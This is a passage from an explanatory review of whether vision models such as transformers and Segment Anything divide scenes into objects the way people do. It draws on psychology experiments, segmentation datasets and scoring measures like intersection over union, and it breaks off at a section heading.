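# Whether vision models pick out the same objects as people

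## How people and vision models divide a scene into objects

Object segmentation is the division of a visual scene into the separate things it contains. People do it all the time, mostly without noticing. Light reaches the eye as patches of brightness and colour, but a person sees cups, chairs and other people. Some computer vision systems outline each object in a photograph. Others learn only to label images or match them with captions, though the numbers they compute along the way may still contain information about which parts of the picture belong together. Psychologists have studied how people segment scenes for about a century, and machine learning researchers now use their experiments to test whether models divide scenes the same way.

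Agreement between people and models is hard to define because one scene can reasonably be divided in several ways. For example, a table might hold two identical mugs with handles, one of them on a saucer. Dividing the scene by *category*, or kind of thing, puts both mugs in one group and the saucer in another. Dividing it by *instance*, or individual member of a kind, gives two separate mugs and a saucer. Dividing it by parts separates each handle from the body of its mug. The scene can also be divided by what moves together, but the result depends on which object is moved. Lifting the mug on the saucer brings its handle along and leaves the saucer behind, while pushing the saucer moves the mug too.

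All of these descriptions of the table are correct, and two more terms help distinguish them. A *segment* is a region of an image that a person or model treats as one unit, and a *mask* is the explicit set of pixels they assign to it. Dividing the scene by instance gives each of the two mugs its own mask, even though they share a category.

### Object selection in people

Object selection here means that a person singles out one thing in a scene for attention, tracking or action, with or without a name for it. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, repeat a test for what counts as one thing, which is to "grab some and pull". The object is whatever comes with your hand. They also report that cognitive scientists think selection begins with a rough grouping, done in parallel across the whole visual field, that produces tentative clusters of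 features, or proto-objects. These depend on positions on the retina, so they change whenever the eyes move. A few of them then get a more durable representation, an object file, which lets the person keep track of a thing across eye movements and while something else blocks the view. Peters and Kriegeskorte acknowledge that nobody has fully specified the mechanism behind any of these concepts.

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century worked out the first cues behind the rough grouping. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, list the best known. People tend to group elements that lie close together (proximity), look alike (similarity), follow one smooth line or curve (continuity), enclose a region (closure) or mirror each other (symmetry). They also tend to group elements that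 move together (common fate). The Gestalt school put all these cues under a single law, Prägnanz, which holds that perception settles on the best organisation that conditions allow. Van Geert and Wagemans (2023), in *Prägnanz in visual perception*, point out that the law must be specified much further before it is useful, starting with what makes an organisation "good". The individual cues have held up better in experiments, although no single one seems essential, and some combinations give a stronger impression of an object than others.

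On the table, the cues conflict. Similarity pairs the two matching mugs, while proximity pairs the first mug with its saucer. The mug hides part of the saucer's rim, but people see one whole saucer because the visible parts of the rim line up, a cue called continuity. Psychologists call this filling-in amodal completion, and it affects how quickly people compare shapes. After a glimpse of a partly covered circle, people are quicker to compare two full circles than two shapes that match only the visible fragment.

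Many psychologists have used reaction times to measure selection. Egly, Driver and Rafal (1994), in *Shifting visual attention between objects and locations*, showed people the outlines of two parallel rectangles. One end of one rectangle brightened briefly as a cue. Then a target appeared at one of the four ends, and the participant responded as fast as possible. The target appeared at the cued end on 75 percent of the trials with a target. When the cue was misleading, the target sometimes appeared at the far end of the cued rectangle and sometimes at the near end of the other rectangle. These two places were equally far from the cue, so if attention simply moved through space, people should have been equally fast at both. They were faster within the cued rectangle, a difference called the *same-object advantage*.

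The effect of objects on attention is small. According to *How Prevalent Is Object-Based Attention?* (Pilz, Roggeveen and colleagues, 2012), participants in the study by Egly and colleagues responded 40 milliseconds faster when the cue marked the correct location, but only 13 milliseconds faster when the target merely shared a rectangle with the cue. Pilz and colleagues ran the rectangle task on 60 people, and on another 120 in a second experiment, and analysed each person separately. Nearly everyone showed the location effect. Only a few showed a significant object effect, and the group averages showed one only when the rectangles lay horizontally.

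Published studies of object-based attention also seem to report more consistent success than they should. In *Excess success in articles on object-based attention*, Francis and Thunell (2022) point out that if each of four independent experiments has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, all four will succeed only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Papers with many small experiments ought therefore to report some failures. For 37 articles with at least four experiments each, they estimated the chance that an exact repeat would succeed as uniformly as the original, and for 19 of the articles it was below 10 percent. They didn't conclude that the effect is imaginary, and their own online study of 264 people found an overall advantage of 14 milliseconds. The advantage was 32.6 milliseconds for horizontal rectangles, with a slight, non-significant reversal for vertical ones.

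That split could also arise because attention moves more easily from side to side than up and down. Clutter is another possible explanation, since the edges of both rectangles lie between a cue on one and a target on the other. In *Neural Mechanisms of Object Prioritization in Vision*, Grignolio, Meyyappan and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by recording brain activity instead of comparing reaction times. Thirty people heard a number that indicated the corner where a target would probably appear. When someone attends to one side of space, the alpha rhythm (roughly 8 to 14 cycles a second) weakens over the opposite side of the brain. If attention spreads through the whole cued rectangle, a vertical rectangle, which lies entirely on one side, should produce a bigger imbalance than a horizontal one that spans both. Vertical rectangles did produce a bigger imbalance, even though the rectangles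 were irrelevant to the task. Clutter around a target can't account for this difference, because it arose before any target appeared, and Grignolio and colleagues argue that easier sideways movement would not produce it either.

Object boundaries probably shape attention, but the reaction-time advantage is an imprecise measure of this. Most individuals don't reliably show the advantage, so it can't be used to determine how one person divides one photograph. Researchers who need to know how people divide a particular image are better off asking them directly.

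Adults also know what mugs are, so recognition can supply a boundary that grouping missed. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke studied infants a few months old because they have few categories to draw on. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (1983), Kellman and Spelke tested 32 infants of about four months. Half watched a rod slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. For the other half, only the top of the rod moved. Each infant saw the display repeatedly until looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then took the block away and showed, in turn, a complete rod and two rod pieces with a gap between them. Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them. Those who had seen both ends move together showed no renewed interest in the complete rod and looked much longer at the broken one, as if they had taken the rod to be whole. The comparison group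 looked about equally at the two.

When the partly hidden object stood still, the preference disappeared, even if its colour was uniform and its edges lined up. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, also reported that infants perceived a moving object as connected just as strongly when its visible parts differed in colour and texture. Three-month-olds took two touching, stationary objects for one despite their different colours, textures and shapes. Other experiments suggest that young infants can detect alignment and symmetry, but they don't seem to use these cues to find objects. Adults who saw the same displays used both motion and the static cues. By seven months, infants had begun to perceive a stationary object as connected when its visible parts matched and lined up. Rutar and colleagues mention some counter-evidence that three- to four-month-olds already respond to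 proximity and connectedness. It seems well supported that infants rely on motion first, but less certain that they rely on it alone.

Spelke also describes an experiment that tested which kind of motion helps infants perceive a partly hidden object as whole. Infants sat in a chair that swung back and forth in front of a partly hidden rod. When the rod stood still, its image swept across their visual field, and they gave no sign of perceiving a whole rod. When the rod moved with the chair, which cancelled the sweep of the image, they showed signs of perceiving a whole rod. The infants relied on the movement of surfaces in three-dimensional space, and movement of the flat image was neither necessary nor sufficient.

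Spelke proposed four principles based on such findings. Under *cohesion*, two surface points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them. Under *boundedness*, two points lie on distinct objects only if no such path links them. Under *rigidity*, people interpret objects as moving rigidly where they can, so they treat surfaces that undergo different rigid motions as different objects. Under *no action at a distance*, people interpret separated objects as moving independently, so they treat two surfaces that move rigidly together as connected unless a gap is visible. Spelke (1994) later regrouped these ideas under cohesion, continuity and contact. In benchmarks of movable objects, machine-learning researchers have since used the term *Spelke object* to mean a bounded collection of matter that moves together when pushed.

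Applied literally, the principles put no boundary between the mugs, the saucer and the table at rest. The first mug touches the saucer, and the saucer and the second mug both touch the table, so all the surfaces are connected and nothing is moving. If someone lifts the first mug, it separates as a unit, handle included. Spelke acknowledged this limitation with the example of a horse and its rider, who touch and move together, so that finding the line between them takes some further process, such as recognising horses and people. The principles still narrow the options, because they rule out an object made of the rider's head and a tree behind it. Some philosophers held that one can pick out only objects of a particular kind, and Spelke answered that recognition can come after a first division of the scene.

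Rutar and colleagues describe an experiment in which people pressed a left or right key to report whether a pictured object was upright or upside down. They responded faster when the object's graspable side matched the responding hand, even though the position of that side was irrelevant to the task. A mug's handle can therefore guide action without being an object in its own right.

### What a vision model computes

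Many of the models that researchers compare with people are *vision transformers*, which first cut the image into a grid of small square patches. A common setup divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into patches 16 pixels wide, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns them into a new list of numbers called the *patch embedding*. The network also adds a list that encodes the patch's position in the image. At this point, the embedding of a patch on the mug's handle reflects only that patch.

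The patches then exchange information through an operation called attention. It shares a name with the psychologists' subject, but it is a weighted average. From the embedding of each patch *i* the network computes three vectors, a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. The weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the key vectors and the sum runs over all patches. The network averages the values with these weights and uses the result to update the embedding of patch *i*. Several such averages run side by side in each layer, and a small network then processes every patch separately. A typical mid-sized model stacks twelve layers. By the last of them, the embedding of the handle patch can reflect the body of the mug, the saucer and the second mug across the table.

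No step in this procedure is defined in terms of objects, so any grouping in the embeddings has to come from training. The studies compare models with quite different training objectives.

The oldest objective trains the network to output the category label that people have assigned to each image. Images of one mug and two mugs get the same label, so the objective does not directly train the network to tell the mugs apart. Image-text matching, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP, replaces labels with captions. The network learns to match each image in a large batch to its caption, and it learns about number and arrangement to the extent that captions mention them.

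*Self-supervised* training uses no human labels or captions. In DINO, two copies of a network receive different crops of one image. One copy, the student, learns to match the output of the other, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. A crop that shows little more than the handle may have to produce the same output as a view of the entire table. In MAE (masked autoencoder), training hides most of the image patches, typically three quarters, and the network has to fill in the missing pixels from the rest. This rewards the network for encoding how a rim or a surface continues. Any of these objectives could plausibly produce something like objects, which is a good reason to measure whether they do.

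The measurement depends on which model output a researcher examines. A classifier outputs a category. For the mug scene, it might return "coffee mug" without indicating where the mugs are or how many there are. A segmenter outputs masks. Some segmenters give both mugs a single mask for their category, while others give each mug its own mask. Patch embeddings contain no masks, so a researcher has to extract a grouping from them, for example by computing the similarity of every pair of patches in the image, which gives a table called the *Gram matrix*, and then clustering similar patches. The result depends on the clustering rule as well as on the model. It is also ambiguous, because high similarity between two patches might mean that they lie on one object or that they show the same kind of thing. A patch on the left mug may resemble the matching patch on the right mug more than it resembles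 the left mug's handle.

### Three questions about alignment

*Alignment* in this field means measured agreement between a model's division of a scene and people's. The word covers at least three questions.

Researchers can compare how people and a vision model divide a scene in three ways. In a scene with two mugs and a saucer, they can test whether the model and people produce the same masks by comparing the pixels each assigns to the first mug. They can also test whether the same judgements are easy and hard for both. Suppose people say at once that two points on the saucer belong together, but hesitate over the tip of a mug's handle and the far side of its rim. A model aligned in this sense would also be slower, less certain or more often wrong about the second pair. Finally, researchers can test whether the relations among the model's representations resemble those among people's, so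 that, for instance, a handle lies nearer to its own mug than to the other handle in both.

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A system that follows colour edges and one that follows depth could draw identical masks around a white mug on a brown table, but different masks around a white mug in front of a white wall. Matching masks on easy photographs are little evidence of which images are difficult for either system. A model that outputs no masks could still organise its patches much as people do.

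To study a model's internal organisation, researchers usually need a *readout*, or probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's embeddings while the model itself stays frozen. For example, they might train a probe to tell from the embeddings of two patches whether both lie on the same object, then test it on new images. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings contain that information in a form the probe can extract, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also compute the answer from colours and positions, so many researchers prefer very simple probes or compare the score with what the same probe achieves on raw pixels.

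Any score against human data also needs a *noise ceiling*, the highest score a model could be expected to reach given how consistent the human data are. If 80 people out of 100 say that two points lie on the same object and 20 say they don't, a model that gives one fixed answer can match at most 80 percent of the individual replies. With graded ratings, researchers often split the participants at random into two halves and correlate the halves' average ratings. If the halves correlate at 0.81, then under the usual assumptions a model that captured the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with either half at √0.81, or 0.9. A model that scores 0.85 is then close to the ceiling, but it would be further below it if people agreed perfectly.

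The noise ceiling counts disagreement between people as noise, but sometimes people disagree because they consistently divide the scene in different ways. For example, half of the participants might count a mug's handle as part of the mug, while the other half count it as a separate object. The average answer would then match neither group, and a model that divided the scene as either group does would look worse than it is.

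## Comparing masks: human segmentations and model segmentations

The most direct way to compare a person with a model is to lay their masks over the same photograph and count pixels. The usual score is *intersection over union* (IoU). For a person's mask *A* and a model's mask *B*, it is the number of pixels that lie in both masks, divided by the number that lie in at least one:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

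Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks with no pixel in common. Suppose a person's mask of a mug covers 1,000 pixels, the model's covers 1,050, and 950 pixels lie in both. The union is 1,000 + 1,050 − 950 = 1,100 pixels, so the IoU is 950/1,100, or 0.86. The two outlines would look nearly the same.

The person might instead have meant only the handle, which takes up 120 of the mug's 1,000 pixels. A model that traces the whole mug perfectly then gets an IoU of 0.12, because the two masks share 120 pixels out of a union of 1,000. A careless outline of the handle, the right size but with a quarter of its pixels in the wrong place, shares 90 pixels out of a union of 150 and scores 0.60. IoU alone doesn't distinguish choosing a different object from drawing the chosen object badly. To separate them, a researcher has to check whether one mask contains the other,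 or look at the pictures. The same problem arises when a model segments a category and the person segments an instance. If the two mugs are the same size, a model that gives both a single mask scores 0.5 against a person who outlined one of them.

IoU also depends on the object's size. If a model's outline of a square object 100 pixels wide extends one pixel too far on every side, the IoU is 10,000/10,404, or 0.96. The same error around an object 10 pixels wide gives 100/144, or 0.69. So for small objects, much of the score reflects how closely the human and model outlines follow the edge.

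Researchers in medical imaging often report the related Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The first pair of mug masks above has a Dice score of 0.93. For any single pair of masks, IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice), so the two scores always rank pairs in the same order, but Dice is higher unless the masks match perfectly or don't overlap at all.

### How far people agree with one another

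An IoU of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing what IoU two people's masks would have with each other. The systematic study of this question began with the Berkeley segmentation dataset, which Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001) presented in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*. Several people segmented each photograph by hand. The researchers asked them to divide the image into pieces that each represented a distinguishable thing and were about equally important, and largely let them choose the number of pieces.

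People drew different numbers of segments, but many of the differences were in level of detail. Where one person outlined a mug, another might outline a body and a handle. Martin and colleagues regarded these as compatible descriptions and designed an error measure that does not penalize them. For each pixel, it calculates the fraction of one person's segment that lies outside the other person's segment. For a pixel on the handle, the handle segment lies entirely inside the mug segment, so the error is 0. In the other direction, 880 of the mug's 1,000 pixels lie outside the handle, so the error is 0.88. One version of the measure keeps the smaller of the two numbers at each pixel, so the disagreement that lowered IoU so much adds no error.

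This leniency means that a map that puts the whole photograph into one segment gets a perfect score against every other map, because its one segment contains all of theirs. The measure is therefore informative only for maps with roughly similar amounts of detail. No scoring method seems neutral, since it must either penalise people for choosing different levels of detail or ignore those differences. Which is right depends on whether the researcher cares about that choice.

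Observers' masks can differ even when the observers share a definition of what to outline. *Deep Learning-Based Segmentation of Peritoneal Cancer Index Regions from CT Imaging* (2026) concerns the regions into which doctors divide the abdomen to score the spread of a cancer. On five CT scans that three observers had each annotated, the observers' masks agreed with one another at an overall Dice score of 0.88 (an IoU of roughly 0.79). A standard medical segmentation network, nnU-Net, agreed with the human masks at 0.82 (an IoU of roughly 0.69). The network came close to human agreement in several regions and fell further behind in others. Five scans is a small sample, and abdominal regions are not everyday objects. But people who look at a kitchen table, unlike these observers, have no established criteria for where each thing ends, so it would be surprising if they agreed more closely about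 anything but the most obvious objects.

*Measuring uncertainty in human visual segmentation* (Vacher, Launay and colleagues, 2023) lists three problems with hand tracing as a record of what people perceive. A smooth stroke takes less effort than a jagged one, so people may draw smoother borders than they see, and some will make more effort than others. Nobody controls how long people look at the image. Each person usually traces an image only once, so the datasets can show that two people differ but not how sure either was.

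### Building a map from same-or-different judgements

Vacher and colleagues replaced tracing with a long series of small decisions. A participant first looks at an image for three seconds and decides how to divide it. In each trial, two small red circles appear on a grey screen for 300 milliseconds, then on top of the image for another 300. The image vanishes, and the participant presses a key to report whether the two marked locations, which come from a coarse grid over the image, belong to the same segment. Pressing a key takes the same effort whether the border is smooth or jagged, and everyone sees the image for the same length of time.

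The next step is to find the map that best explains the replies. Suppose the image has *K* segments. Each location *i* gets a list of *K* probabilities that add up to 1, where *p*ᵢ[*k*] is the probability that the location belongs to segment *k*. The probability that locations *i* and *j* belong together is then

*p*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *p*ᵢ[*k*] *p*ⱼ[*k*].

With two segments, a location with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another with (0.8, 0.2) are in the same segment with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. An optimisation procedure adjusts the probabilities at every location to minimise the squared error between these predictions and the observed share of "same" replies for each tested pair. In most reconstructions, the procedure also moves each location's probabilities towards the average of its neighbours' probabilities. In simulations with a known answer, this smoothing made the reconstructed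 maps two to three times more accurate.

The procedure doesn't need every pair of locations. A 16 by 16 grid has 256 locations and 32,640 possible pairs, but only (*K* − 1) × 256 unknown probabilities, where *K* is the number of segments. With up to five segments, there are at most 1,024 unknowns, and Vacher and colleagues collected one reply for each of 1,024 pairs, about 3 percent of the total.

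Assigning each location to its most probable segment gives an ordinary segmentation map. The probabilities also show where that map is uncertain, which Vacher and colleagues summarise as *entropy*, −Σₖ *p*ᵢ[*k*] log *p*ᵢ[*k*]. With two segments and base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 for a location that certainly belongs to one segment, about 0.47 for one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 for one that is evenly split.

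To check that entropy tracks real uncertainty, Vacher and colleagues made artificial images from two regions of striped noise. The stripe orientations in the two regions were clearly different in the easy image and overlapped heavily in the hard one. Fifteen people judged each image, in five blocks of 242 trials. Entropy was significantly higher for the hard image, by about one standard deviation (*p* = 0.011). People were uncertain mainly along the border between the regions in the easy image, but across the whole picture in the hard one. Comparing only the masks would have missed most of these differences, because the two groups' segmentation maps looked very similar apart from a few noisier spots.

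Vacher and colleagues also ran the method on eight cropped photographs from the Berkeley collection, with 64 participants who could choose how many segments to use. The reconstruction allowed for five segments but recovered only three in most of the images and two in the others. In one picture, the dry grass at the top sometimes formed its own segment but more often went with the ground. In another, branches partly covered the sky, and people grouped the area around them sometimes with the lower branches and sometimes with the sky. They point out that each map pools the replies of eight people, so it can't show whether individuals were unsure or whether confident individuals disagreed.

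Pooling replies causes another problem, because the formula treats locations as independent once their probabilities are fixed. That assumption works better for a blurry border than for a choice between part and whole. Suppose again that people split evenly over whether the mug's handle is a separate object. Everyone groups two points on the handle together, and everyone groups two points on the body together, but only half group a handle point with a body point. No set of probabilities can reproduce all three results. The first two require every point to belong to one segment with certainty, and then a handle point and a body point must be grouped together either always or never. The fitted map can therefore only approximate the replies, and it will appear to show uncertainty that no participant felt.

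Later studies avoided pooling by collecting a complete set of responses from each person. Biswas, Vacher and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural scene segmentation dynamics reveal iterative Bayesian inference*, mainly to study reaction times, but the maps are also useful on their own. They reconstructed 58 maps from 21 participants, who each divided the image into a set number of segments. In a picture of an elk, for instance, people separated the elk, the water, the grass and the trees. Biswas and colleagues report that maps of the same image were broadly alike but differed between individuals in fine detail. Fixing the number of segments probably made the maps more alike, since it removed much of the freedom to choose a level of detail.

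*A Multimodal Framework for Understanding Perceptual Segmentation of Natural Scenes In Autism* (Williams, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) used the same task with 24 neurotypical participants and 13 participants with autism. The experimenters told participants that no segmentation was right or wrong. A map took 225 to 900 trials, depending on the number of segments, which ranged from two to five.

Williams and colleagues compared two people's maps using mutual information, which measures how well the segment label at a location in one map predicts the label at the same location in the other. Unlike IoU, it doesn't require first matching one person's segments to the other's. To account for chance agreement, they compared the result with those from 10,000 versions with one map's locations shuffled.

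The maps of the two groups looked broadly comparable, but participants with autism were slower and their segmentations were more idiosyncratic. The size of that difference is uncertain because at most five people from each group segmented each image. The method also relies on people following the instructions, because it records the division they choose to report, which may not be the one they perceive. After finishing a block, one participant explained that they had divided the picture into four quadrants instead of the segments they perceived. The quadrants were clearly visible in the reconstructed map, and Williams and colleagues excluded the block.

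A model can produce probability maps of this kind too. In *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics*, Biswas and Coen-Cagli (2026) take features from a network trained to classify images and use them to sort the pixels into a set number of segments. The algorithm alternates between estimating which segment each pixel probably belongs to, given the current description of each segment's features, and updating those descriptions from the assignments. A smoothing step makes neighbouring pixels likely to share a segment. Their main purpose is to explain how neurons in the visual cortex respond over time, but they also compare the model with people. The model's entropy is high along borders that largely match the contours people drew for the Berkeley dataset. For most images, the algorithm reached the same map from different random starting points, but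 for some it settled on distinct divisions. Because the comparison with people relies on hand-drawn contours, it provides little evidence about whether the model is as unsure as people are.

### What annotators are told to outline

Most of the masks that researchers use to train and test models come from large annotation projects, and each project has its own rules about what gets a mask. The mugs on the table would be masked differently under each set of rules.

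COCO, a collection of everyday photographs from 2014, has masks for individual members of 80 listed categories. The list includes cups but not saucers, so annotators who followed it would outline both mugs but not the saucer, and wouldn't outline a handle separately. Where many members of a category crowd together, one mask may cover the group. ADE20K, a dataset for parsing entire scenes, is meant to have a label for every region, including walls and floors. Many of its objects also have separate masks for their parts, so a handle could have its own mask inside the mug's. EntitySeg's annotators don't use a fixed list. They outline each coherent region, such as a mug or a stretch of wall, so the saucer gets a mask. The masks don't overlap, so the handle is part of the mug's mask.

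Much of the agreement between annotators therefore comes from the rules. A model that segments the mugs but not the saucer divides the table correctly by COCO's standard but incompletely by EntitySeg's. Its score on either dataset measures both how well it has learned a convention and how well it locates edges. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) note in *SAM 3* that datasets with a fixed vocabulary also have ambiguous cases, but that their makers reduce them by choosing the categories carefully and defining each one clearly.

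### Segment Anything and the ambiguous click

Meta's Segment Anything models don't use a list of categories. *Segment Anything* (Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, in which a user indicates an object, for instance by clicking on it, and the model returns a mask. One network turns the image into embeddings, another encodes the click, and a small decoder combines the two.

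A click on the mug's handle could mean the handle or the whole mug. Kirillov and colleagues explain that if a model can return only one mask, and its training data contain both answers for similar clicks, it will learn to average them. Here the average would mark the handle firmly and the rest of the mug faintly, which matches neither answer. Their model therefore predicts three masks by default, because they observed that three levels (whole, part and subpart) are usually enough. During training, only the mask closest to the annotator's answer counts towards the error, so the other two can cover other readings of the click. The model also gives each mask a confidence score, so a program that needs a single mask can take the one with the highest score.

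Earlier systems had also tried offering several masks. *conSAMme* (2025) traces the idea from early methods, which generated a varied set of masks and then chose one, to MultiSeg, which output the whole set. *conSAMme* tries to make the masks from a click consistent with one another as parts and wholes. It stops at two levels because, at the time of writing, no dataset of individual objects had masks for the parts of parts. For the same reason, Segment Anything's third level is hard to compare with human segmentations.

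Returning several masks per click also complicates the scoring. Suppose the model returns perfect masks of a mug and its handle, along with some smaller region, and is most confident about the mug. If the person meant the handle, the most confident mask gets an IoU of 0.12, while the best of the three gets 1. Scoring the best of three fairly tests whether the model can trace what the person had in mind. But this method uses the reference mask to choose among the model's masks, so it doesn't show whether the model and the person would have picked the same thing.

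Kirillov and colleagues used Segment Anything to help build its own training set. In the first stage, professional annotators made masks by clicking on objects and backgrounds in a tool that ran the model, and the researchers retrained the model on the results. The second stage combined automatic masks with assisted annotation. In the third, the model processed 11 million images without annotators and produced 1.1 billion masks, about 100 per image. A person looking at the same photographs would surely not single out 100 things in each. The set is closer to an inventory of possible segments, and none of its levels depends on which parts would move together if someone pushed them.

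SAM 3 also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and finds, outlines and, in video, tracks every instance. It scores separately whether the named thing is in the image and how well each candidate region matches, then multiplies the two scores. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on LVIS, a benchmark with a long list of categories, without training it on that benchmark. They report an average precision of 48.8, against 38.5 for the best earlier system. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model ranks correct masks above false ones. A mask counts as correct if its IoU with a reference mask passes a threshold.

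A phrase can still leave it ambiguous what to segment. Carion and colleagues give the examples of "mouse", which could be an animal or a device, and "large", which depends on who is judging. Even when the word is clear, people can disagree about the extent of the object, such as whether a mirror includes its frame. Blur and occlusion can also hide where an object ends. To account for this ambiguity, Carion and colleagues collected test annotations from three experts and changed the scoring so that more than one interpretation can count as valid. This improves on a single reference mask, although annotations from three experts can't show how common each interpretation is among people in general.

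People also judge masks in SAM 3's annotation pipeline. One model proposes phrases for an image and another proposes masks. Annotators accept or reject each mask and check whether any instance is missing, and human correctors fix the failures. Carion and colleagues trained language models on the annotators' verdicts to take over part of the checking, which roughly doubled the rate of annotation. They describe the models' accuracy at checking as close to human. Judging finished masks is a looser test than asking people to make their own, because someone who would have outlined only the handle may accept a clean mask of the entire mug when asked whether it shows a mug.

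### From a high score to human-like selection

A high IoU on new photographs is good evidence that a model can put borders where annotators put them, but it does not establish that the model selects objects as people do, for several reasons.

Segment Anything's masks agree with people's partly because of how the model was trained. It learned from annotators' masks in the early stages of its data collection, then generated the 1.1 billion masks of the full dataset without annotators, so the human influence on its training was mostly indirect. A model that correctly outlines an unfamiliar tool has still learned something general about where people draw borders, though it could rely on different cues than people do. Models can also influence annotators, who may keep a suggested border that they would not have drawn themselves. A reference mask made with a model's suggestions is therefore a slightly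 easier target for the next version of that model than one made from scratch.

Object selection also includes deciding what to single out, and with Segment Anything the user makes much of that decision by clicking. When prompted with a phrase, SAM 3 needs a name for the object, whereas people can pick out a thing before they know what it is, and on Spelke's account so can young infants. When Segment Anything runs without a user, it returns masks at several levels of detail across the whole image and does not choose among them.

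Scoring against a single reference mask can also mislead when people disagree about which object is meant. Suppose ten people point at the mug's handle and outline what they had in mind. Six outline the whole mug and four outline only the handle, all of them perfectly. If a benchmark keeps only a mask of the mug, a model that outlines the mug scores 1 and a model that outlines the handle scores 0.12, even though four of the ten people outlined the handle too.

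Keeping all ten masks and averaging the IoU doesn't fully solve this. A model that always outlines the mug averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.65. Two of the ten people, picked at random, agree with each other at only 0.53 on average, so the model appears to exceed human agreement even though four of the ten outlined the handle and it never does. A second model that outlined the mug 60 percent of the time and the handle 40 percent of the time, as the people did, would average only 0.58. Average IoU favors a model that always gives the most common answer, so a score at or above the level of agreement between annotators doesn't by itself show that a model divides scenes the way they do.

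Vacher and colleagues instead use squared error, which is lowest when a model's predicted probability matches the share of human replies. If 60 percent of replies group a point on an object's handle with a point on its body, a model that predicts 0.6 has an error of 0, while a model that predicts 1 has an error of (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. A segmenter has to supply probabilities to be tested this way, and the confidence score attached to a mask is not necessarily an estimate of how many people would choose that mask.

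Vacher and colleagues designed their method so that researchers can fit any segmentation algorithm to the replies. But Coen-Cagli and Mamassian (2025), in *Are we ready to tackle perceptual segmentation of natural scenes?*, write that current machine-learning maps still need to be aligned with human maps from such tasks. They attribute the delay partly to computer vision's exclusive focus on performance benchmarks. There is some evidence from other tasks that performance doesn't always match agreement with people. Athreya (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on grouping tasks that don't involve masks and found that several leading commercial models agreed with people less than their benchmark accuracy would suggest.

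Another obstacle is the number of trials needed to collect the human maps, which grows with the square of the grid's resolution. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of the 16 by 16 grid covers 196 pixels, more than the entire handle in the example above. A grid that coarse can show whether people separate the mug from the saucer, but probably not whether they separate the handle from the mug.

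## Judging whether two points lie on the same object

A researcher can test whether people separate a mug from its handle without mapping the whole image, by putting one dot on the handle and another on the body and asking whether both lie on the same object. Vacher and colleagues combined hundreds of such answers into a map. Other researchers keep the pairs separate and measure how long people take to judge each one. People may all agree that the handle belongs to the mug, but take longer to answer when one dot is on the handle than when both are on the body.

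In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) used this two-dot task to compare nine vision models with 72 students. They asked whether the models' patch embeddings can predict which pairs of dots people find hard.

### The two-dot experiment

The photographs came from COCO, and in each one an object covered the centre of the image and a second object overlapped it. One dot always lay at the centre. An algorithm used COCO's masks to find four places for the other dot, two on the central object and two on a different object. In each pair, one place was about 3 degrees of visual angle from the centre and the other about 6 degrees. Both pairs used the same distances so that nobody could work out the answer from distance alone.

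The two points were on the same object or different objects, and either close together or far apart, which gave four conditions for each image. With 255 images, there were 1,020 trials to analyse. Each participant saw each image in only one condition, so about 18 people answered each trial.

Participants first saw the central dot for half a second, then both dots on an empty screen for a second. The photograph then appeared with the dots flickering over it, and they pressed a button for "same" or "different" as fast as they could without sacrificing accuracy. They had to keep looking at the central dot, because otherwise the reaction times would have included the time it takes to look from one dot to the other. The trial ended if their gaze moved more than 1 degree away, which happened in 7 percent of trials.

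Participants' answers matched COCO's masks 90 percent of the time, and between 89 and 92 percent in every condition. They were faster when both dots lay on one object, the same-object advantage that Egly and colleagues found with rectangles. They were slower when two dots on the same object were farther apart, but distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. Adeli and colleagues report a similar advantage in all eight directions from the centre, whereas the advantage with rectangles had depended heavily on the rectangles' orientation.

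Response times for the two kinds of trial still overlapped a lot. Using times averaged over participants, a randomly chosen "same" trial was faster than a randomly chosen "different" trial 71 percent of the time when both had close dots, and 62 percent when both had far dots. For single responses, the figures fell to 59 and 55 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

Some of the advantage for same-object trials might come from the answers people had to give. In many matching tasks, people report a match faster than a mismatch, and here the two kinds of trial required different answers. In the rectangle task, people gave the same response wherever the target appeared. The effect of distance within an object is better evidence about grouping, since all of those trials have the same correct answer.

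Adeli and colleagues also report that, within the same condition, people took longer when a boundary inside the object ran between the dots, when the dots lay on parts with different textures, or when a dot was on a narrow part or near the object's edge. Responses were also slower when the image contained several objects of the same category. On the kitchen table, we would expect people to answer slowly when one dot is on an object's handle and the other is on its body, or when the dots are on two matching mugs.

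The experiment measures how hard people find the judgement when they agree with COCO's annotators about what the objects are, so it can't show how people divide a scene when they disagree. Adeli and colleagues removed images in which the intended object was ambiguous. COCO's masks determined the correct answer, and participants heard a tone when they got it wrong, so they could learn COCO's conventions. The main analyses used only correct responses. If someone answered incorrectly because they considered a handle a separate object, those analyses left out their reaction time.

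### Why slow answers suggest harder grouping

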